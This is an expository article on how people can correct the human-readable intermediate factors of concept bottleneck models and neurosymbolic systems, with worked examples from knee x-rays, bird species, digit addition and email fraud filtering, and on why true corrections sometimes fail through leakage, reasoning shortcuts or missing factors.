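# Human correction of intermediate factors in systems that combine neural networks with explicit decision rules

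## Two-step decision systems and the case for human correction

Some AI systems reach a decision in two steps. A neural network first turns the raw input, such as a photograph or an email, into a short list of values that people have names for. A simpler stage then computes the decision from that list. Because the list is readable, a person can correct a wrong value after the system has made its prediction and have it compute the decision again. This is useful because someone who cannot check a whole decision may still be able to check one of the values it is based on.

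### The two-step structure

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a system of this kind to grade osteoarthritis from knee x-rays. Radiologists grade the disease by looking for signs such as bone spurs, hardened bone and a narrowed space between the bones. The system's neural network outputs ten numbers, each rating one of these signs at one place in the joint, such as spurs on the inner side of the thighbone. A second, much smaller network computes a severity grade on a four-level scale from those ten numbers alone. If the first network mistakes an imaging artifact for a bone spur, a radiologist who notices the mistake can change that one number, and the second network will compute a new grade.

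In these systems, a *factor* is a human-readable intermediate value, such as "bone spur: severe" or "striped chest: yes". Most papers call it a concept, and some call it an attribute or a symbol. The *encoder* is the neural part that turns the raw input into factors. The *decision stage* computes the final decision from the factors, and it can be a linear model, a small network, a set of rules or a logic program. *Factor correction* means replacing a predicted factor with a value supplied by a person and recomputing the decision. Papers usually call this a test-time intervention.

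The encoder g maps an input x to a list of factors ĉ = g(x), and the decision stage f maps the factors to a decision ŷ = f(ĉ). To correct the third factor, a person replaces ĉ₃ with her own value c₃, and the system evaluates f again on the edited list without rerunning the encoder.

A *concept bottleneck model* is one in which the input can affect the decision only through the predicted factors. Many neural networks instead predict factors as a side task, with one output for the bone spur and another for the grade, both computed from the image. As Koh and colleagues point out, editing the spur value in such a network doesn't change the grade, because the grade doesn't depend on it.

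*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-step design to distinguish two species of sparrow by six visual factors. In its illustration, the encoder misses a striped chest, so the system names the wrong species. Switching "striped chest" on is enough to correct the answer.

Neurosymbolic AI, the field that combines neural networks with explicit logic, has systems of the same shape. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, describe a programming language in which a neural network supplies facts to a logic program. They call a fact that comes from a network a *neural predicate*. Their running example takes two images of handwritten digits and computes the sum. The programmer writes a single rule:

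`addition(ImageX, ImageY, Z) :- digit(ImageX, X), digit(ImageY, Y), Z is X + Y`

Here `digit` is the neural predicate. The two digits are the factors, the network behind `digit` is the encoder, and the addition rule is the decision stage. The network gives a probability to each of the ten possible digits, so the program gives a probability to each possible sum by adding up the pairs of digits that produce it:

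P(sum = 8) = Σₐ P(first digit = a) × P(second digit = 8 − a)

If the images show a 3 and a 5 and the network classifies the 5 as a 6, the most probable sum is 9. A person who corrects the second digit to 5 gets 8, and can predict that result because the decision stage is ordinary arithmetic. The radiologist cannot be as sure what grade a correction will produce, because a small network turns her ten numbers into the grade.

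The two designs differ in how the encoder learns its factors. Koh and colleagues trained theirs on x-rays for which radiologists had recorded the signs as well as the grade. Manhaeve and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of digit images labelled only with their sum. The second method requires much less labelling, but nothing in its training data ties a factor directly to its name.

### Where the idea comes from

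Computer vision researchers were building two-step systems well before either of these. *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (Kumar, Berg and colleagues, 2009) describes a system for deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In the first step, 65 trained classifiers each score one describable trait, such as eyeglasses, grey hair or a round jaw. A final classifier then compares the two photographs' scores. Because labels were the main constraint, the group paid online workers to mark the traits and kept a label only when three workers agreed. They collected over 125,000 such labels in a month for less than $5,000.

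In the same year, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) used 85 attributes to describe 50 kinds of animal in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*. They wanted the system to recognise animals from descriptions of their attributes, without any training pictures of those animals. Kumar and colleagues wanted accuracy, and neither project was intended to enable human correction.

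A year later, *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop* (2010) described a system that involves a person in a process similar to twenty questions. The system asks someone who does not know, for example, a bird's species simple questions about its appearance, and combines the answers with its own analysis of the image. This is more a forerunner of factor correction than an instance of it, because the person answers questions rather than reviewing values the system has already filled in. The method allowed for wrong answers, which much of the later work on correction did not.

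Neural networks trained to predict answers directly from pixels then became more accurate than the attribute systems, and the two-step design seemed to trade accuracy for readability. Koh and colleagues revived the design in 2020. They showed that a bottleneck model could come close to a standard network's accuracy on bird species and match it on knee x-rays. They presented the ability to edit factor values as the main advantage, reporting that accuracy rose when true values replaced wrong ones.

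By late 2026 neurosymbolic researchers were making the same case for their own systems. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) write in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that neural predicates act as an interpretable bottleneck, much like the factors of a concept bottleneck model. A user can trace which symbols led to a prediction, correct the errors, and potentially fine-tune the model on the corrections so that it does not repeat the errors. They say this works only if the logic is simple enough to follow and the network and the rules give the symbols the same meaning. They add that the trace is faithful to the logical computation but does not explain how the network arrived at its symbols.

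### What a person can change, and who the person is

In their claim, Marra and colleagues conflate correcting one case with changing the model. A third option is to overrule the system.

A radiologist who changes a system's knee grade from 3 to 2 overrides its final decision. She must be able to grade the knee herself, and the system's decision stage contributes nothing to the outcome. With factor correction, she only has to mark that something the system identified as a bone spur is not one, and the system recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues expect this to be most useful where the factors are easier to judge than the decision. For example, many people can see the colour of a bird's wing without knowing the species.

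*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) studies *deferral*, in which the system itself hands a question to a person. The model can defer separately on each factor and on the final decision. Such a system could refer one bone spur to the radiologist and still compute the grade, or fill in all the factors and leave the grade to her.

Changing the model or its rules, by contrast, affects every later case. For example, *Right for the Right Concept* (2020) studied systems that had learned features that happened to accompany the right answer in the training images. People examined the systems' symbolic explanations and marked the ones that relied on such features. Further training penalized the marked explanations, which steered the model away from them.

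In its original form, a factor correction applies to a single input, so the system will detect the same nonexistent spur in the next x-ray with the same artifact. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) proposes a memory that stores past corrections and reapplies them when a new input resembles an old one. This spares people from repeating themselves, but a mistaken correction can spread to cases nobody looked at.

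Factor correction differs from two similar operations. One is editing the input itself so that a factor changes, which *Measuring What Matters* (2026) lists separately from correcting the predicted factor. The other is testing a hypothetical, as when a radiologist sets the joint space to normal, knowing that it is narrow, to see whether the grade depends on it. Editing a factor also implies nothing about cause and effect in the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong swelling value can improve the predicted grade, even though reducing the swelling would not change the arthritis.

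The people who might correct factors also vary, though papers often call them just "the user" or "the expert". *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) distinguishes end users without domain knowledge from domain experts, and people who take part in most decisions from people who supervise and step in when something goes wrong. For factor correction, these distinctions reduce to three kinds of people.

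The first is the end user whom the decision affects. A patient has good reason to check a report on her own knee, but few patients can read an x-ray. Bogani and colleagues also built a system for a task that requires less expertise, sorting emails into legitimate and fraudulent, with factors such as "time pressure" and "reply request". The recipient of an email can judge these factors as well as almost anyone, although two recipients may disagree about how much pressure counts as "time pressure".

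The domain expert who handles the case, such as the radiologist, can read the signs, but she can usually also make the decision without the system. Correcting factors is therefore worth her effort only if it saves her time or improves on her own judgement.

The last role is the overseer, who is responsible for many cases but sees few of them closely. Scaraggi and colleagues describe a security team in which an AI system ranks incoming alerts and a separate module selects which rankings to pass to an analyst, such as those with low confidence. Even a skilled analyst cannot correct a wrong factor in an alert she never receives.

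### The argument for correction and its four assumptions

The argument for factor correction is that it provides a fallback when the encoder misreads an input, as any encoder sometimes will. If the decision stage is sound, bad decisions come from bad factors, which are the part of the system that people can read. A person can therefore repair a decision by correcting them, without understanding the network or making the decision from scratch. Koh and colleagues think the approach is promising in fields like medicine, where the stakes justify an expert's time and standard signs often define the diagnosis.

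Bogani and colleagues observe that researchers generally assume visible, editable factors will help people rely on a system to the right degree, but that evidence from actual users remains limited. Pugnana and colleagues write that work on concept bottleneck models assumes that a person can tell when a correction is needed and always supplies the right value. They call both assumptions unrealistic given the cost of labour and the frequency of human error. They also note that such work often assumes a set of factors complete enough to determine the decision. Koh and colleagues add the condition that the predicted factors correspond to the true ones.

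The following sections test these four assumptions one by one. Shortfalls in them compound. If a person notices 80% of the factor errors that spoil a decision, knows the right value for 80% of those, and works with a system that then gives the right answer 80% of the time, she repairs about half of the spoiled decisions (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). This estimate leaves out the correct factors that she changes by mistake.

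**Noticing the wrong factor.** The knee system shows ten values, most of them close to right. A radiologist who checks only a few against the image may miss the error, but checking all ten amounts to reading the x-ray herself. How well people find errors can be measured by the *hit rate*, the share of wrong factors they edit, and the *false-edit rate*, the share of correct factors they edit. The hit rate means little without the false-edit rate, because a person who edits every factor has a perfect hit rate.

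Koh and colleagues set aside the problem of knowing the right value by using an "oracle", a procedure that copies the true value from the dataset. Such a test is a *simulated correction*, in which no person takes part. The copied values are themselves human readings. Two radiologists recorded the narrowing of the joint space in each knee, with a procedure for settling some disagreements, but a single reader recorded all the other signs.

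Changing the "bone spur" value corrects the grade only if the decision stage uses that value as a measure of bone spurs. Koh and colleagues suggest checking this by measuring how accurately the encoder predicts each factor on held-out data, but they warn that the check can mislead if those data share the quirks of the training set. The assumption can fail through *leakage*, where factor values carry information beyond what their names describe, or through *reasoning shortcuts*, where the system reaches correct decisions from factors that don't mean what their names suggest.

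The factors in a two-step system may not suffice for the decision. The x-ray dataset originally recorded 18 signs besides the grade. Koh and colleagues dropped eight of them, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays, which left the encoder too few examples to learn from. As a result, a radiologist who sees a cyst has nowhere to enter it. Designers could make up for missing factors by letting the decision stage receive the image as well. But information about the bone spur could then reach the grade directly from the image, and correcting the spur value would no longer fully determine how the spur affects the grade.

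## How an edited factor changes the decision

### Recomputing from a mixed list

When a person edits some of the factors, the system keeps the encoder's values for all the others. Let S be the set of factors she edits and c_S the values she supplies. The decision stage then receives a mixed list, which Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, write as

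c̃ = {c_S, ĉ_∖S}

Here ĉ_∖S stands for the encoder's predictions for every factor outside S. The new decision is ỹ = f(c̃), with the same f as before.

Suppose an email filter uses two factors, A for "time pressure" and B for "reply request". Its decision stage computes

score = 2A + 2B − 1.5

and passes the score through the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), to get the probability that the email is fraudulent. The filter flags anything above 0.5. For one email the encoder reports A = 0.9 and B = 0.1, so the score is 0.5 and the probability 0.62, and the filter flags it. The recipient sees no time pressure in the email and sets A to 0. The score drops to −1.3 and the probability to 0.21, and the filter lets the email through. If she had instead set only B to 0, the score would have been 0.3 and the probability 0.57, and the flag would have stayed.

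Factors A and B have the same weight, but the encoder was off by 0.9 on A and by only 0.1 on B, so correcting A moves the score by 1.8 and correcting B moves it by 0.2. The score started 0.5 above the threshold, so only the correction to A is large enough to reverse the decision. Setting B to 0 makes the list of factors more accurate but doesn't change the decision.

The decision stage could also be a logical rule, such as "flag the email if A or B holds". If the rule uses only yes and no, A counts as yes and B as no, so the filter flags the email. If A is changed to no, the filter no longer flags it. Setting B to 0 has no effect, since the rule already treated it as no. A probabilistic logic program, like the digit-adding one described earlier, calculates with the probabilities instead of converting them to yes or no. If the two factors are independent, the probability that at least one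 holds is 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B), which is 0.91 before any edit. The table shows the same edits under this rule, under a rule that requires both factors, and under the weighted score.

| Edit | Weighted score | "A or B" | "A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| A set to 0 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B set to 0 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Both set to 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted score approximates the rule "A or B". When both factors are 0, the rule excludes fraud, but the weighted score still gives it a probability of 0.18. Under "A and B", confirming that one factor is absent is enough to rule out fraud, so the person has no reason to check the other.

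### Training the decision stage for corrections

In the email example the weights were given, but in practice the decision stage learns them. What it learns from affects how well it responds to edits. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. Each uses examples with an input x, its true factors c and the right decision y. Each measures error with two losses, L_C for a predicted factor and L_Y for the decision.

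In *independent* training, the two parts never meet. The encoder learns to predict the true factors, and the decision stage learns from the true factors:

g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c), and f minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y)

In *sequential* training, the encoder learns in the same way, but the decision stage then learns from the finished encoder's predictions, errors included:

f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y)

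In *joint* training, both parts learn at once from a combined loss:

f and g minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)]

In joint training, the number λ sets how much weight the factors get relative to the decision. As λ approaches 0, the factor labels lose their influence and the system becomes an ordinary neural network. When λ is very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

Corrections usually work best with independent training, because they supply the same kind of value that the decision stage was trained on. The other two schemes train the decision stage on predicted values, which have a different distribution. For example, if the encoder usually outputs 0.7 when a bone spur is present, a sequentially trained decision stage learns what 0.7 implies and may never have received a 1 during training.

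The independent model is somewhat less accurate when nobody corrects its factors. On the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues measured an error of 0.435 for the independent model and 0.418 for each of the other two. After they replaced all ten factors with true values, the independent model had the lowest error of the three.

A later comparison by Singhi and colleagues isolates the cause better because their independent and sequential models shared one encoder and differed only in the decision stage. They plotted accuracy against the number of corrections and measured the area under the curve. For bird species, the area was 2,653 with independent training, 2,580 with joint and 2,461 with sequential. Independent training also led on animal photographs, but it was level with sequential training on a set of celebrity faces with only eight factors.

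After a real correction, the list of factors contains a few true values among many predicted ones, and none of the three schemes prepares the decision stage for this mixture. Some newer models therefore simulate corrections during training. Singhi and colleagues describe a model whose loss penalises wrong decisions both before and after a series of corrections, and gives more weight to those made after.

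### Why a "yes" cannot always be copied in

A person's answer about a yes-or-no factor amounts to a 1 or a 0. In many classifiers, though, the decision stage takes a raw score for each factor rather than a probability. The encoder computes this score, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The logistic function converts it into a probability for display. In the sequential and joint bird classifiers that Koh and colleagues built, the decision stage received the raw scores.

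Entering a 1 or a 0 in a slot that expects a raw score would misstate the correction. A raw score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, so the system would treat a firm "no" as complete uncertainty. A raw score of 1 corresponds to only 73%, and full certainty would require an infinite score.

To enter a person's "yes" for a factor, Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the scores that factor received across the training images. For "no" they used the 5th. If the scores for "black wing" ran from −6 at the 5th percentile to 4 at the 95th, a "yes" would become 4. With independent training, a person's answer can be entered directly as 1 or 0, because the decision stage was trained on those values.

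Koh and colleagues call this conversion ad hoc. It enters "yes" as the 95th percentile of a factor's scores on the training images. If fewer than 5% of those images show the factor, that percentile may be the score of an image without it, and "yes" would be entered as a low score. They suspected that the conversion partly explained why their joint bird model responded poorly to corrections. To test this, they trained a version whose decision stage received probabilities, so that they could enter corrections directly. This version responded better to corrections, but before any were made it misidentified 22.4% of the birds, compared with 19.9% for the version with raw scores.

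### Simulated corrections on knees and birds

The main evidence that corrections improve decisions comes from simulated corrections, starting with those of Koh and colleagues. They used a program in place of a person to make the corrections, and they say that showing a benefit for real radiologists would require more careful human studies.

On the knee x-rays, the program corrected factors in a fixed order, chosen beforehand on separate data. (A later section covers how to choose that order.) Koh and colleagues measured the root-mean-square error, which is roughly the typical distance between the predicted and true grade on a scale from 0 to 3. Correcting two of the ten factors reduced it from above 0.4 to about 0.3. They were surprised that corrections helped less when they replaced the small network in the decision stage with a single linear formula, even though the two versions had been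 about equally accurate before any corrections. They could not explain why.

The bird task has 200 species and 112 yes-or-no factors, many of which describe the same property, such as "red wing" and "black wing". The program corrected such factors as a group, on the assumption that a person asked about the wing would name its colour. It left a factor alone if the relevant part of the bird was not visible in the photograph. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after corrections to several groups, partly because the program picked groups at random and many were irrelevant to the bird. In a similar model built by Singhi and colleagues, it took about 13 corrections per image to raise accuracy from 68% to 90%.

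The bird results are weaker evidence than the knee results because of how the dataset defines a "true" value. The original labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If most of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labeled "black wing". The labels therefore describe the species, not the individual bird. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that a simple linear classifier given all 112 true values named the species correctly every time. Correcting a program with these values therefore gradually gives it the answer. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because they rely on the assumptions that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species look alike. The knee labels describe individual x-rays, and two knees with the same grade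 can show different signs.

### Recent models

Simulated correction also improves newer models on much larger tasks. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested one on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their model scores each photograph and each category name on the same several thousand factors, then picks the category that matches best. Each match counts only the five factors that contribute most to it.

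The edit adds a fixed amount to the predicted score of each factor labelled as present in the photograph, rather than overwriting the score, and the model then repeats the matching. The amount is half of the 90th percentile of the positive scores. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 81.74% to 87.06%, as the edits corrected 41.08% of the wrong decisions and made 2.67% of the right ones wrong. On the bird photographs, accuracy rose from 76.46% to 83.16%, with 60.67% of the wrong decisions corrected and 9.92% of the right ones made wrong. Adding an amount four times as large lowered ImageNet accuracy to 77.26%, and replacing the whole list of scores with ones and zeros lowered it to 49.4%, a kind of failure discussed in the next section.

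To test whether the factors' meaning mattered, Shi and colleagues also shuffled the labels so that each photograph had the same number of edits as before, but to the wrong factors. Accuracy was then 81.08% on ImageNet and only 53.54% on birds. The gain therefore depends on editing the right factors, not just on raising some scores.

It is less clear how much of the gain a person could achieve. The labels came from an object-detection program, and people who audited a sample of its positive labels agreed with 90.7% of them. But for the training images, Shi and colleagues had the detector look only for factors on a list generated for the photograph's correct category. If they labelled the test images in the same way, the labels partly reveal the correct category. Another of their tests suggests that this could matter. Removing every factor outside the correct category's list, without correcting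 anything, raised accuracy from 81.91% to 86.46%, which is most of the improvement they obtained from the edits.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, changed how the model is trained rather than how its factors are edited. To reduce leakage, they added a penalty on how much information the factors carry about the input. They then corrected groups of factors in random order. In their plots, accuracy rises with each corrected group in models trained with the penalty, but dips partway through in jointly trained models without it.

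Their averages support this only in part. On animal photographs, accuracy averaged over all stages of correction was about 92% with the penalty and 85% without it. On birds, it was 65.6% with one version of the penalty and 54.4% without it. The 65.6% average is below the 72.7% reported for that kind of model before any correction, which is hard to reconcile with a steady rise.

### Spreading one correction to related factors

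In all the models described so far, an edit changes only the factors that the person edits. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the extra work this causes with a yellow warbler, a bird that is yellow all over. If a user tells the system that the bird's main colour is yellow, a yellow crown should become more likely too. An ordinary concept bottleneck model keeps the encoder's original value for the crown, so the user has to correct it separately. Three kinds of method update related factors automatically.

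Singhi and colleagues add a small network, which they call a realignment model, that takes the mixed list c̃ and outputs a revised value for every factor. The system keeps the values the person set and uses the revised values for the other factors. To train the model, they simulate a series of corrections and penalise the difference between the revised factors and the true ones. The model can be added to a finished system without changing its encoder or decision stage.

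With realignment, the bird model reached 93.9% accuracy after about 16 corrections instead of about 24. On animal photographs, reaching 98% accuracy took 12 corrections instead of 19. Realignment improved the factors more than the decision, because the decision was often right well before all the factors were. Cutting the factor error on the animals to a tenth took about 16 corrections with realignment and more than 60 without. Realignment helped little on the celebrity faces, where accuracy stayed below 38% even after all eight factors were corrected.

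Vandenhirtz and colleagues describe the relations between factors explicitly. Their encoder outputs a normal distribution over the raw scores of all the factors, with a mean μ for each one and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how strongly each pair of scores varies together. After a correction, the standard formula for a conditional normal distribution gives the new means of the other factors:

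new μ_∖S = μ_∖S + Σ_∖S,S Σ_S,S⁻¹ (η′_S − μ_S)

Here η′_S stands for the raw scores that represent the person's corrections. When one factor is corrected, the other factor's mean shifts by the change in the corrected factor's score, times the covariance of the two factors divided by the variance of the corrected one.

Suppose the warbler's "yellow main colour" has a score of −1 and its "yellow crown" a score of −0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 38%. Suppose also that both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8. If the user's correction raises the main colour's score by 2.5, to 1.5, the crown's score rises by 0.8 × 2.5 = 2, also to 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 82%. The decision stage now receives a yellow main colour and, most likely, a yellow crown.

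The percentile conversion causes a new problem here because it can move a score in the opposite direction to the user's answer. Suppose the encoder gave the main colour a score of 5, and the 95th percentile is 4. A user who confirms that the bird is yellow would then lower the score by 1, and the formula would make a yellow crown less likely. Vandenhirtz and colleagues avoid this by requiring the score to move in the direction of the user's answer. They also limit the move to a region of plausible values, because a huge shift would outweigh the encoder's information about the other factors. For a single factor with their default setting, the limit is about 2.6 standard deviations.

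Their model outperformed ordinary bottleneck models under simulated correction, most clearly after only a few corrections, the case that matters most in practice. It ran as fast as those models, while an older method that predicts the factors one after another took 15 times as long to run on test images. The older method matched or outperformed the new model once nearly all the factors were corrected.

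Retraining a whole system to add such a distribution may be impractical, for example if a regulator has already approved it. In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) instead add a part that predicts the covariances and train only that part, leaving the rest of the system unchanged. This took about 12 minutes, compared with more than two hours to train a full stochastic model. Averaged over the whole series of corrections, the modified system was about as accurate as the full model and more accurate than the original system, but it was less accurate than the full model for the first few corrections. Switching off the added part restores the original predictions exactly. They tested the method only on bird images.

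The third approach, by Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, treats the input, the factors and the decision as parts of one puzzle. Neural networks compute an "energy", a number that is low when the parts fit together well:

E(x, c, y) = E_class(x, y) + λ_c E_concept(x, c) + λ_g E_global(c, y)

The first term measures how well the decision fits the input, the second how well the factors fit the input, and the third how well the factors fit the decision and one another. To make a prediction, the system searches for the factors and the decision with the lowest total energy. After a correction, it holds the person's values fixed and recomputes the remaining factors and the decision. If a person corrects a factor to "yellow breast", "yellow belly" also becomes more likely, because the third term gives lower energy to combinations seen in training.

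This improved the factors more than the decisions. Before any correction, the model got all 112 bird factors right for 71.3% of the photographs, compared with 39.6% for the best alternative. Its factors were also more accurate than those of the other models at every level of correction. But once corrections began, its decisions were less accurate than those of an ordinary bottleneck model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the strict bottleneck in the other models, where even a few correct factors can change the decision substantially. In their model, the first term lets the image influence the decision directly, and corrections do not change that term.

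Some of the success of all three approaches probably comes from the bird labels. Every bird of a species has the same labels, even though individual birds vary, so a few true values narrow down the species and with it all the remaining values. The gains do not depend entirely on these shared labels, since Vandenhirtz and colleagues also found gains on everyday photographs that a vision-language model had labeled individually. Because the simulated corrections were always right, these tests cannot measure the harm when a mistaken correction spreads to factors the person never looked at.

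Marcou and colleagues apply the same idea to systems that make up for missing factors with additional, unnamed values computed from the image. A correction normally leaves these values unchanged, so they may still reflect the error the person has just fixed. Marcou and colleagues include the unnamed values in the normal distribution, so correcting a named factor also updates them. They also train the system to make the right decision when all the named factors have their true values.

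The main test used only 22 of the 112 bird factors and added 20 unnamed values. Accuracy was 68.2% without corrections and above 90% with all 22 factors corrected. A linear classifier given only the true values of those 22 factors reached 84.9%, so the unnamed values added useful information without preventing the corrections from working. The special training was essential when there were many unnamed values. With 500 of them and no such training, correcting the factors barely changed the accuracy.

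## When a true correction does not repair the decision

In most of the simulated corrections described so far, true factor values improved the decision. In other experiments, true values had little effect or made the decision worse. The cause can be what the factor values contain, the list of factors, the way a correction enters the system, or an unusual input.

### Leakage

Suppose a system distinguishes two species of sparrow, A and B, and one of its factors is "striped chest". Both species have striped chests, so the true value of this factor doesn't help to tell them apart. The stripes are fainter in species A, however, and the encoder outputs about 0.62 for A and 0.93 for B. Both values count as "yes", so the encoder gets the factor right every time. A decision stage trained on these values can learn to use the difference between them:

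score for species B = 20 × (striped chest − 0.775)

For a photograph of species A with a stripes value of 0.62, the score is −3.1. The logistic function converts this to a 4% probability of B, so the system correctly names A. A person who sees stripes in the photograph then sets the value to 1, which raises the score to 4.5 and the probability of B to 99%. Her entry was true, but it made the decision wrong because it removed the difference between 0.62 and 0.93 that the decision stage used.

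Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage with mutual information. This quantity, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. A factor value leaks information about the decision if

I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y)

that is, if the encoder's value for the factor reveals more about the right decision than the true value does. If the two sparrows are equally common, the true value of "striped chest" provides 0 bits of information about the species. The encoder's value provides 1 bit, which is enough to settle it. A value can also leak information about another factor, as when the number for "black wing" varies with the colour of the tail.

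Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to how these models learn. Training penalises the encoder if its value for a factor doesn't reveal that factor, but not if the value also contains other information. The value could in principle encode the whole image.

One experiment used computer-drawn scenes in which the task was to name an object's shape, and the listed factors gave almost no information about it. Two kinds of model that reduce each factor to a yes or no before deciding named the shape correctly in 29.7% of scenes. An ordinary concept bottleneck model was correct in every scene, so its factor values must also have contained information about the shape. Knowing those values also removed about 21% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, which was irrelevant to the task.

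Koh and colleagues jointly trained a knee model with the factor weight λ set to 0.01 instead of 1, so training did little to keep the encoder's predicted factors close to the true ones. Correcting the predicted factors to their true values then slightly increased the error in the grade.

Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found the same effect in a system that classifies photographs of skin disease as benign or malignant from 22 factors. Corrections raised the error under sequential training and two versions of joint training, regardless of the rule used to choose which factors to correct. For joint training, the researchers tried four values of λ between 0.01 and 5, and the error rose with all of them. They suspect leakage but also think 22 factors may be too few for the task, and their experiment can't separate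 the two explanations.

An experiment in *Measuring What Matters* isolates the cause. The task is to sort drawings of fictional robots into two types by their body parts. In one version, an image-and-text model, rather than people, labelled the factors in the training data. An ordinary bottleneck model trained on those labels was right 71.9% of the time without corrections, but only 53.6% after a program had corrected every factor the model was uncertain about. The researchers then tried rounding the model's own values to 0 or 1 instead of correcting them. This changed none of its yes-or-no answers, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. The model had been relying on information in the unrounded values, which any correction removed. The same drop occurred on two real datasets.

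One remedy is to pass only yes-or-no values to the decision stage. This stops a value like 0.62 from carrying extra information, but Shin and colleagues found that it makes the system less accurate before corrections. Almudévar and colleagues instead add a training penalty that pulls each factor value towards a fixed target, 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". The encoder would then have to output about 3 for both sparrows. A person's "yes" also becomes 3, with no need for percentile conversion. Galliamov and colleagues' penalty, described earlier, has a similar purpose.

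In tests on everyday photographs and birds, the error of ordinary bottleneck models sometimes rose as corrections accumulated, while models with a weak or moderate penalty improved the most. On animal photographs, where little information had leaked, all the models responded about equally well to corrections. Without corrections, the strongest penalty reduced accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5% on birds and from 100% to 30.1% on the computer-drawn shapes. Almudévar and colleagues do not consider this a defect, because the lost accuracy came from information outside the named factors.

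### Reasoning shortcuts

Factor values that are plain yes-or-no answers can also be wrong even when the decision is right. In *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, Bembenek and Murray (2024) show this with the digit-adding task. They call a system *output correct* on an input if its final answer is right, and *symbol correct* if its factors match the true ones. Given images of a 3 and a 5, a system that reads them as 4 and 4 still returns 8, so it is output correct without being symbol correct. If the rules are sound, though, right factors do guarantee a right answer.

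A person checking this system sees that the first image shows a 3 and corrects the system's reading of 4. The system now adds 3 and 4 and returns 7. Her correction is true and the rule is sound, but the correction has made a right answer wrong. The answer becomes right again only when she also changes the second digit to 5.

A system can learn such misreadings systematically. Suppose every training pair contains one even and one odd digit. A network that reads each even digit as one higher and each odd digit as one lower misreads every digit but still gets every sum right. For example, it reads a 4 and a 3 as a 5 and a 2, which also add up to 7. Adding pairs such as two 3s to the training data would rule this out, because two identical digits can sum to 6 only if each is a 3.

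Bembenek and Murray show that for some rules, training on final answers alone cannot guarantee the right factors, whatever the network, the training method or the amount of data. They give the example of exclusive or, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still produces the right output for every input. They add that many useful rules tie the factors more closely to the answer, which gives training a better chance of producing the right factors.

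*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives an example from driving, where either a red light or a pedestrian is a sufficient reason to stop. A system that confuses the two still chooses the right action, even if its training data include every combination of lights and pedestrians. Suppose a pedestrian is crossing while the light is green, and the system reports "red light: yes" and "pedestrian: no". If an overseer notices the green light and corrects only the "red light" factor, the decision changes from "stop" to "go". *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) warns that this confusion also leads to poor decisions in new situations where the difference between the two matters.

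The most direct remedy is labelling some of the factors. According to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), a single labelled image of each digit can determine which reading is right, because it establishes what each digit looks like. Designers can also examine the rules before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) attributes shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. For example, if no rule connects two groups of factors, the factors within each group can swap meanings without affecting the other group.

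### Missing and unused factors

Even if every factor matches its name, the list of factors may be too short. Shin and colleagues measured this effect on artificial data with 100 factors. Correcting all 100 reduced the error to zero, but when they hid half of the factors from the system, correcting all the others left an error of about 13%.

After Shin and colleagues corrected all 22 factors on the skin photographs, the error was still about 29%. This figure averages the error rates for benign and malignant cases, so random guessing would give 50%. The dataset has 48 factors, but they used only the 22 present in at least 50 images. It isn't clear how much of the remaining error correcting the other 26 would have removed.

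In the robot task, *Measuring What Matters* traces the error to foot styles missing from the factor list. A robot's type depends partly on whether its feet are pointed or flat, and there are ten styles of foot. The list named only the six styles in the training images. Among the test robots, 40% had one of the other four styles, so the true value of every foot factor was "no" for them. After a program had corrected every factor, the model classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. With a single factor for pointed or flat feet, the figures were 91% and 93%.

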